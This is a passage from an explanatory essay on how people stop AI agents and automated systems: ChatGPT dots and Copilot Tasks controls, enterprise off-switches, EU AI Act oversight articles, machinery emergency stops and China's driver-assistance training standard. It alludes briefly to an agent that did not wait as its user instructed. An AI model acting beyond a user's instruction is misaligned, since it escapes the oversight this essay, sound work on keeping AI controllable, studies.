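3. The user opens the Scheduled page, which OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes, to pause separately scheduled tasks, and checks ChatGPT Work and Codex for delegated jobs.
4. The user disconnects the apps involved. Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* gives the path as the profile menu, then Customize, then Plugins.
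5. If the dot should also lose what it has learned, the user deletes it.

Only the first step is quick enough for an emergency. In the fourth, a user who disconnects a calendar to keep a dot out of it may also lose the calendar in ordinary chats, because dots share their app permissions with the rest of ChatGPT. The fifth is necessary because users cannot delete a dot's memories one by one.

Resetting a dot may be the closest thing to an emergency stop. In September, according to Search Engine Journal, a reset deleted the dot's conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks together. The user would not have to work out which task caused the problem, but would lose everything useful the dot had learned.

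Microsoft's Copilot Tasks is simpler. Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* explains that one click on an "interrupt message" button stops a running task, and that users can pause, turn off or delete scheduled ones. Microsoft states that tasks do not start unless the user asks for them, so users should have less unexpected activity to track down.

The table lists several controls and what each one leaves in place. It includes Workspace Intelligence, which gives Google's Gemini assistant access to an organisation's email, files, chats and calendars.

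| Control | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pausing a dot | Separately scheduled tasks and delegated jobs |
| Disconnecting an app from a dot | Information the dot has already retained |
| Deleting a dot | Chats, files and memories that ChatGPT saved separately |
| Pausing a ChatGPT task that new Gmail messages trigger | The connection to Gmail |
| Changing an app's permission in ChatGPT | The connection and any access already granted |
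| Interrupting a Copilot task | Scheduled tasks, which have their own controls |
| Switching off a data source in Workspace Intelligence | Access to that source for up to 48 hours |

The third row comes from Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* and the fourth from OpenAI's questions and answers on its Google apps. The fifth is probably the easiest to misread. OpenAI explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT asks before it uses an available action. Changing the setting to "ask first" changes how the agent behaves, but the agent still has access to the account.

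Revoking access can take more steps than granting it. Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center* lists five steps for disconnecting Manus, another AI agent, from a Facebook account. The user logs in and goes to Accounts Center, opens "Your information and permissions", selects the Manus connection, disconnects it, and confirms. The user can reconnect later by logging in to Manus. The confirmation step is reasonable because it prevents accidental disconnection. But the first screens have such general titles that a user in a hurry would have to guess that an AI agent is listed under "information and permissions".

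### Instructions are weaker than permissions

Much of the advice to new users consists of rules to give the agent. Tom's Guide suggests seven for dots, including never to send a message unless the user has approved the exact wording, and to ask before deleting files or cancelling services. These rules are sensible, but they are the same kind of safeguard as Yue's instruction to wait. The article warns that giving a dot a privacy instruction "isn't the same as restricting its access", and recommends disconnecting any app the dot should not use.

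OpenAI has stricter controls on some actions. A dot cannot complete a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service, without the user's approval and a biometric check such as a fingerprint. However, a dot can also make approved purchases with a payment card that the user has saved on a shop's website. Users who know only about the biometric check may believe that it protects every purchase.

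Approval requests also give users a chance to stop an agent before it acts. In its December announcement, OpenAI says dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. This could make the remaining requests more effective, since people who see many prompts start approving them without reading them, just as pump users may clear alarms after repeated false ones. But it also gives users fewer chances to notice that a dot has misunderstood what they approved.

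OpenAI requires users of ChatGPT agent to supervise its work on certain websites in a "watch mode". Their attention is likely to fade over time, as it does with driver assistance, so watch mode will protect them better during a short payment than during an afternoon of online research.

### Whether users can find the controls

Help pages describe how a control works when someone uses it correctly, but they don't show whether people can find it. OpenAI's December announcement mentions tests of whether dots follow instructions, such as drafting an email and waiting for approval to send it. It gives no figures on how many users can pause a dot, how long they take, or whether they know what is still running afterwards. The company could easily collect these figures by asking a sample of users to pause a dot and then say what they think will happen to their scheduled tasks.

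A complete stop is hard partly because it has several parts. If a user has to find k controls, and has the same independent chance q of finding each, the chance of finding them all is

P = q^k

If users had to find four controls and had a 90% chance of finding each, only about 66% of them would stop everything. The 90% is an invented figure, and in practice someone who finds one control is more likely to find the next. But the calculation shows how a company could make every control fairly easy to find and still leave a third of its users with something running. A single switch that paused the dot, its scheduled tasks and its delegated jobs together would avoid the problem, and users could then restart the parts they wanted.

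Designers can also make refusal harder than acceptance, which critics call a "dark pattern" or "deceptive pattern". Typical examples are a large button for accepting beside a faint link for declining, a refusal spread over several screens, and a setting that switches back on after an update. The position of a switch may matter even when nobody intends to deceive, as seems to be the case with lane systems in cars. AI features that are on by default probably stay on partly because some users have not noticed them or cannot find the switch. A company's count of people who have a feature switched on therefore does not show that they chose it.

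An extra step can be legitimate. Deleting a dot destroys work that the user may want, so a confirmation screen is appropriate. Pausing it destroys nothing, so it should take one action from any screen that shows the dot working. As a rough check for tricks, users can compare the number of steps needed to turn a feature on with the number needed to turn it off.

The best time to teach the stop control is during set-up, when the user is already following instructions. Engadget's guide describes users naming the dot, choosing its appearance, and reviewing the permissions of each app they connect. Having them pause and restart the dot as well would add a few seconds and give every user some practice with the control, which a sentence in a help centre they may never open would not.

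### Who can switch it off at work

Employees often have less control over an AI feature than people using it at home. Dots became available by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces on 18 November 2026, unless the organisation's administrator had opted out. Before that date, an administrator had to enable them.

Administrators have finer controls than employees. According to Search Engine Journal, they can separately disable a dot's cloud browser, network access and cloud computer. They also decide which apps the organisation allows, although OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warns that plugin installation and access to the underlying app are controlled separately. OpenAI also cautions that restricting what an agent can do directly in an app does not necessarily restrict information that ChatGPT has already copied from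 it. An employee who notices a problem can pause their own dot, but only an administrator can stop the feature for everyone, so the organisation should tell staff in advance which administrator to contact.

An administrator may also hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent, because doing so could interrupt other people's work. Microsoft warns those who manage agents on its Foundry platform that stopping or deleting an agent affects computing resources that may serve several teams or organisations. The administrator therefore needs to know beforehand which services share the agent's resources.

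Even a successful switch-off may be slow or incomplete. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* reports that Google's Workspace Intelligence, launched in April 2026, reached customers within one to three days of the announcement, with access to every user's data by default. According to Google's documentation, switching off a data source can take up to 48 hours to have full effect. That delay may be acceptable when an organisation is changing its policy, but not when it has just discovered the assistant revealing confidential files.

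The same article distinguishes hiding an AI feature from stopping the processing behind it. A company can remove an assistant's button from the screen while the software continues to send data to a model. Justin Henkel, head of information security at the software company SolarWinds, advises customers to verify that disabling a feature stops data from reaching the model or another company, and that no storage or logging continues. Robert Kirk, who runs the consultancy InterGen Data, suggests checking whether traffic to the model still leaves the organisation's network. Ordinary employees cannot do either check, so they have to rely on the IT department to tell them whether the feature is fully off.

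### Contracts, questionnaires and rehearsals

Some buyers try to settle these questions before installing the software. TechTarget recommends asking a vendor whether users or administrators can disable an AI feature, whether disabling it stops data from going to the model, whether the setting stays in place after upgrades, and whether the vendor can add other AI features without approval. Buyers can also write the answers into the contract. Kirk points out that a vendor can remove or rename a setting in a later release without breaking the agreement, but a contractual promise about customer data still applies.

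It is unclear how many organisations ask such questions. One executive told TechTarget that legally binding statements from vendors about AI are "emerging" in procurement, which could mean a few buyers or many. The article also cites an Ernst & Young poll of 500 US executives, in which 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. Ernst & Young sells advice on managing AI, and most of the people TechTarget quotes sell software or consulting, so they have an interest in making the problem sound serious. The poll also measured approval and oversight, which a project can have without anyone knowing how to switch it off.

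A contract can help with slow harms, such as a vendor using customers' files to train a model, but not when an employee's AI assistant is sending the wrong attachment to every client. The employee then needs a control they can reach, preferably one they have used before.

EU trading firms test their kill functions every year. None of the specialists TechTarget interviewed describes a similar exercise for office assistants, though some employers may run one. A team could run a simple exercise on a quiet afternoon by pausing its agents, checking the email and file systems to confirm that no further agent actions appear, and doing the next hour's work by hand. The next section covers the EU's general duty to make staff who use AI competent with it.

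The last part matters because the work remains after the software is switched off. Kirk described a large broker-dealer that had spent months agreeing on a list of words for a system to look for in employees' emails. The firm then added a language-processing tool, which searched beyond the approved list and flagged millions of items, far more than staff could read. The firm shut the system down, but someone still had to review the emails for possible violations.

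## The EU AI Act and China's driver-assistance standard: who must be taught

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for private purposes. Deployers have duties towards the staff who work with the system. An EU firm that runs an AI tool over its employees' emails, as that broker-dealer did, is a deployer. Summer Yue was using an agent on her own email, so she would not have counted as one, and the Act would not have required anyone to teach her how to stop the agent. China has gone further for driver assistance. From 1 January 2027, a mandatory standard there includes requirements for training users, many of whom drive their own cars.

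### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of regulated products that need an independent assessment, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the deployer and on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

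*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the order in which a provider should deal with risks. The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then adds controls, where appropriate, for those it cannot remove. Information for deployers comes last, with training "where appropriate". This order is sensible because a design change such as the MCAS redesign, unlike a checklist, protects passengers even when the crew is slow to react.

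Providers must also consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have. Boeing misjudged what it could expect of airline pilots. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them but, unlike the FDA's guidance on insulin pumps, Article 9 does not expressly call for a test of whether users can stop the system. A regulator could still reasonably expect one, because the Act requires that people can oversee these systems effectively.

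The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and its *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. The table compares both with the steps a user must complete to switch off an automated component.

| Step | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies |
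| Identify the component | Overseers understand what the system can and cannot do |
| Recall the off switch | Instructions describe the measures for human oversight |
| Work the control | Overseers can use a stop button or a similar procedure |
| Confirm that it is off | The system can halt in a safe state, but the Act mentions no indicator |
| Resume the task | Nothing specific |

Under Article 14, an overseer must be able both to disregard, override or reverse a particular output, such as the rejection of a job application, and to interrupt the whole system. The overseer must also be free not to use the system in a given situation. Providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

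Whether stopping a system leaves it in a "safe state" depends on what the system does. A program that sorts job applications is safe once it stops. An insulin pump that stops is safe for a few hours, and a trading algorithm that stops may leave its owner with billions of dollars of shares. In cases like the last two, the user needs a fallback. The required contents of the instructions include maintenance, hardware and record-keeping, but not how to do the task without the system. A careful provider would add this anyway, perhaps in the required description of known circumstances that can lead to risks.

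The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Authority matters because people hesitate to stop a system when they are not sure they are allowed to, as Knight Capital's technicians may have done. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

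But Article 26 does not specify how much training staff need, how often they should repeat it, or how an employer can tell whether it has worked. The sailors on the USS John S. McCain had qualifications, and their officers had assigned them to the console. An employer could address this with a yearly exercise like the one EU trading firms must run on their kill functions.

### Why private users fall outside these duties

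The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, and a separate clause exempts people using AI in this way from deployers' obligations. Both provisions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The exclusion sensibly spares private users duties that few would want, such as keeping six months of logs for a home assistant. But because the Act directs instructions and training to deployers and their staff, the exclusion also leaves private users out of the group to be taught.

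The table applies the rules to people like those in the earlier cases.

| Person | Whom the AI Act requires to help them learn |
|---|---|
| Nurse overseeing a hospital's own high-risk AI device | The hospital |
| Patient using the same type of device at home | Nobody |
| Employee using an AI assistant at work | The employer |
| The same employee using the assistant at home | Nobody |
| Police officer moving a company's robotaxi | Nobody |
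| Owner of a car with driver assistance | Nobody |

The police officer is a professional but does not use the robotaxi under the police force's authority or operate it on the company's behalf. A nurse treating a patient who has brought their own insulin pump is harder to classify, because the hospital did not choose the pump, but its staff may have to take it over. Hospital staff in the earlier studies were least prepared for this situation.

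Private users still benefit from the rules on design. If a provider has to build a stop function into a high-risk medical device, the patient at home gets it too. Other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety also apply, and the rules on medical devices have their own requirements for instructions. But an ordinary email assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 14 does not require its provider to include a stop button. The Act is even less likely to cover Yue's agent, because it exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency.

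### A softer duty to teach staff about AI

One teaching duty in the EU AI Act covers all AI systems, including office assistants. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to promote "AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, such as contractors. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition does not mention stopping a system, but an employer would find it hard to argue that someone who does not know how to pause an agent is ready to run it.

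*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Previously, organisations had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as far as they could. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

The old version did not demand success either, because "to their best extent" allowed for staff who failed to learn, but it did require employers to do their best to bring people up to a sufficient level. A regulator could point to staff who did not know how to stop an agent as evidence that an employer had not done its best. The new wording changes that aim, so an employer who offered a general online course on AI has a good argument that it complied, whatever the staff learned.

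The EU's stated reasons are that a strict duty does not suit every kind of organisation and adds to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. It also argues that literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. The first reason has some force, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements does not need the same training programme as a bank. But the old article already required organisations to consider the context of use and the people affected, so a bakery could have complied with a short talk. The EU could have kept the old standard for software that acts by itself and relaxed it for software that only writes text.

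In exchange, the European Commission and the member states now have to support organisations' efforts, and the Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply. These could repair some of the damage. If one showed an employer having staff pause an agent, check what was still running and continue the work by hand, many firms would probably copy it, since following an official example is the easiest way to avoid criticism.

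### Later dates, and products that escape them

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without a standard, a provider has to guess what an adequate stop function looks like, so some delay was defensible.

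Many systems already on the market, however, will not have to comply, because the duties apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union also made clear that this exemption covers every unit of a model. If a manufacturer sells the first insulin pump of a new type in July 2028, it can go on selling identical pumps for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer using an older recruitment system would not have to assign a trained overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

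This could discourage companies from redesigning a confusing off switch, because the redesign may count as a significant change, which would make the whole product subject to the new rules. A small change to the control would probably not count.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for those products. Pump makers might then follow the medical device rules on instructions instead of Article 13. This would not harm patients if the rules are equivalent, and it might help them, because medical device makers are used to writing for patients as well as hospitals.

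Most of the Act has never applied directly to cars and aircraft. They are on a list of products for which the EU writes corresponding requirements into each sector's laws. The EU added machinery to that list in July 2026.

### Machinery: an emergency stop and instructions for everyone

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that the Machinery Regulation now contains the main technical rules for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add AI requirements to it that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on design and instructions, including Articles 13 and 14, and a few others on quality management, record-keeping and incidents.

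The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent and trained. As the amended Act is worded, the general duty on AI literacy does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery either. A warehouse therefore has no duty under the Act to support its staff's learning about the AI that keeps a robot from hitting people, although an office that uses a chatbot has such a duty for its staff. The gap is smaller in practice because the EU's workplace safety laws require employers to train workers on the equipment they use, but those laws do not mention automation bias or the authority to stop a system.

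The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and its rules on stopping are much more concrete than the AI Act's. Most machines must have at least one emergency stop device. The exceptions are hand-held machines and machines where such a device would not reduce the risk.

1. The control must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quick to reach.
2. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks.
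3. It must work whatever mode the machine is in.
4. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device.
5. Releasing the device must not restart the machine, but only make it possible to restart.

The third rule would rule out a control like the engine button on the Lexus near San Diego, which worked differently once the car was moving. The fifth guards against an accidental restart like that of MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. (Neither cars nor airliners fall under the Machinery Regulation, which covers products such as industrial robots and robot lawnmowers.)

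Private buyers are also better off under this law than under the AI Act. If a machine is for non-professional users, the manufacturer must write instructions that suit the level of education and understanding such users can reasonably be expected to have. Instructions can be digital, but non-professional users must get the essential safety information on paper. The instructions must also cover what to do after an accident or breakdown, which comes closer to describing a fallback than anything in Article 13. But these are still only instructions, and nobody has to check that a user, such as the owner of a robot lawnmower, has read them.

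### When poor instructions become a defect

EU law also gives companies a financial reason to teach private users, although liability arises only after someone has suffered harm. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

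A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the instructions for installing, using and maintaining it, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the particular needs of its intended users. An AI assistant with a stop command that nobody could find might therefore be defective even if the command worked. People can also claim for the loss of data they did not use for work. A user whose assistant destroyed family photographs could have a case against the company that sold it, though not against volunteers who gave away open-source software outside any business.

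According to the directive's preamble, warnings and other information do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by adding them. This answers one of the main objections to teaching users, that it lets companies replace good design with more warnings.

After the Card Sound Road crash in Florida, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose car was found defective would owe an injured bystander full compensation, even if a third party, such as the driver, had also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of that compensation from the driver. A driver injured through their own mistake could still receive less, or nothing. Carmakers in Europe therefore have more reason than American ones to make sure that drivers understand the car, or to design it so that misunderstandings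 do less harm.

### China's standard for driver assistance

China's new mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, places a training duty on driver-assistance products that applies before anyone is hurt. The standard was approved on 27 June 2026, according to *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国标发布* (2026), a report in the industry newspaper China Electronics News. China's earlier driver-assistance standards were voluntary.

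The standard covers systems that keep to one lane, those that can change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it sets requirements for their functions, data recording, safety and user training. A draft released in April applied to goods vehicles as well as passenger cars, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), so the rules were meant for professional as well as private drivers.

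Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had combined driver assistance, and more than 30% had the navigation type. When the feature is this common, a carmaker cannot assume that buyers are enthusiasts who chose it and studied it.

Navigation systems are the most complex of the three types because the car may change lanes or leave a motorway without the driver requesting that manoeuvre. *Research on the Latest Domestic and Foreign Regulations of Automobile Products* (Yang, Zhu and Wen, 2025), by three engineers at a Chinese automotive research institute, identifies the risks as drivers disengaging from the driving task and misusing or abusing the system. Training can correct misuse caused by ignorance, but it does little about deliberate abuse, which calls for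 a camera that monitors the driver and a system that withdraws its assistance.

"User training" could mean a video, a tutorial with questions, or an examination. AutoTechInsight's summary does not specify which of these the standard requires, whether drivers must pass a test before first use, or when a car must lock out an inattentive driver. The rule's effect will depend largely on these details. A video that plays once on the screen is not much better than a manual. A test makes people pay attention, as XPeng's tutorial does, but the teaching experiments described earlier suggest that knowing the answers does not reliably lead drivers to switch the system off at the right moment.

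George McGee got around his strikeouts by briefly pulling over. A lock-out has to last longer than it takes to pull over if it is to be more than an inconvenience. A driver who keeps triggering it should also have to do something that addresses the cause, such as repeating a lesson on why the system shut off.

China had already set some rules on what carmakers tell their customers. The Chinese government's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, a guide to approving, recalling and updating connected cars, requires makers of cars with driver assistance to have a system for informing users. It also bars them from using names or advertising that suggest the car can drive itself. This ban supports the training requirement, because a misleading name contradicts what drivers are taught.

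The AI Act relies on employers to teach users. Employers can send staff on a course and test them, but private users have no employer to do this. China's standard relies on the carmaker, which can teach every driver through the car's screen and, if the rules require it, keep the feature locked until the driver has finished the lesson. The same method would suit AI assistants. A company could require users to pause an agent once before first using it, just as it can require them to connect an email account.

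### UN Regulation 171 and Euro NCAP

European cars with driver assistance come under UN Regulation 171, an international rule for approving such systems. It requires carmakers to provide free information in addition to the manual, such as videos or web pages, in language that non-specialists understand. The information must cover the driver's responsibilities and the system's limits, and the carmaker must not mislead customers about what the system can do. Drivers must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time. After repeated or prolonged inattention, the car must disable the system until the driver next starts the car.

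The regulation therefore guarantees that the information exists and that the controls work, but it does not require a lesson or test. Its lock-out is stricter than the one McGee got round, although a driver can still end it by switching the car off and on again. The information also competes with other owners' online videos, which are often more entertaining.

Euro NCAP, the independent body best known for its crash-test ratings, cannot impose requirements, but its ratings influence buyers and therefore carmakers. Its current protocol for driver assistance, *Assisted Driving* (2026), covers motorways and roads between towns. Since its first ratings of driver assistance in 2020, Euro NCAP has considered whether a system's name and publicity exaggerate its abilities, how clearly the car displays the system's status, and whether the driver can steer along with the system without the system resisting.

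That last criterion sensibly favours a system that stays on when the driver steers around a pothole, since drivers may stop steering for themselves if each small correction switches the assistance off. But if the assistance stays on through a firm turn of the wheel, a frightened driver can be left unsure whether they have taken over. A clear display and a separate, obvious way to switch it off can meet both needs.

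These ratings assess the product and its publicity, not what drivers know. Euro NCAP could also test drivers' knowledge by giving 20 people who have never driven the car only the information and training a new owner receives, then asking them to switch off the automated steering while keeping the speed control on. Carmakers would soon improve their tutorials if the result affected a car's rating.

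### Should instruction be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory lessons is that the people at risk include those who never chose the product, such as Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. Countries already make people pass a test before they drive, mainly to protect others, and that test could naturally be extended to cover systems that change what the driver has to do. Compulsory lessons also reach people who would never open a manual and who probably need the lessons most.

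Cost is the objection that the EU took most seriously when it softened the literacy duty. For a short lesson in a car, the cost to each driver is small. The lesson is worth its time if

m × w < q × H

where m is the length of the lesson in hours, w the value of an hour of the driver's time, q the probability that the lesson prevents a serious crash by that driver, and H the cost of such a crash. Suppose an hour is worth €18 and a serious crash costs €1 million (both invented figures). A ten-minute lesson then costs €3 per driver, and it pays for itself if it prevents one serious crash among about 333,000 drivers. That is a low bar, but it is not zero, and no experiment described so far has shown that a lesson of this length clears it. For a small employer with dozens of AI tools, the sum is different, because someone has to choose or write a course for each tool and keep it up to date.

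A second objection is that people will click through whatever stands between them and the feature. This is a serious problem for a page of warnings. It is a smaller one for a test, since a driver who guesses can be made to start again, and it is smallest when the lesson is to practise the action itself. If the car won't unlock the assistance until the driver has practised switching it off by braking, the driver can't skip that step. The exercise can be done in a car park and needs no quiz.

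A lesson that unlocks the feature for the whole car reaches only the first buyer, not second owners, borrowers or renters. The car could instead unlock the feature for each driver, using a personal key, a phone or the camera that already monitors the driver's face. This would reach nearly everyone, but carmakers would then hold a record of who drives each car and how well they did in the test, which many people would reasonably dislike. Governments could avoid this by adding driver assistance to the ordinary driving test. New drivers would then learn the general principles whatever car they later borrowed, but they would still have to learn each model's controls, and the test would not reach people who already have a licence.

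The strongest objection to compulsory lessons is that they may shift blame onto the people who take them. A carmaker can use a driver's test result in court as proof that the driver knew better, as Tesla already uses its warnings in the McGee case. An employer could likewise use a training certificate against the person overseeing an AI system. European law offers some protection, since under the Product Liability Directive a defective product remains defective even if users are informed about the defect, and the AI Act puts design before training. A legislator who makes lessons compulsory should add a rule that passing them does not reduce the manufacturer's responsibility for the product.

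On balance, compulsory instruction is justified for driver assistance, because a mistake can kill a stranger and the lesson takes minutes. The lesson must include practice, however, and every new driver must have to complete it. The case is weaker for most office software, which can harm its users but rarely does so within seconds. Agents that spend money or send messages fall in between. Requiring users to rehearse the stop control during set-up would take so little effort that it would be justified even if it helped only a few people. A completed lesson is evidence only that the user was once shown how to switch the system off, so in all three cases the regulator should require companies to publish how many users can still do it some months later.
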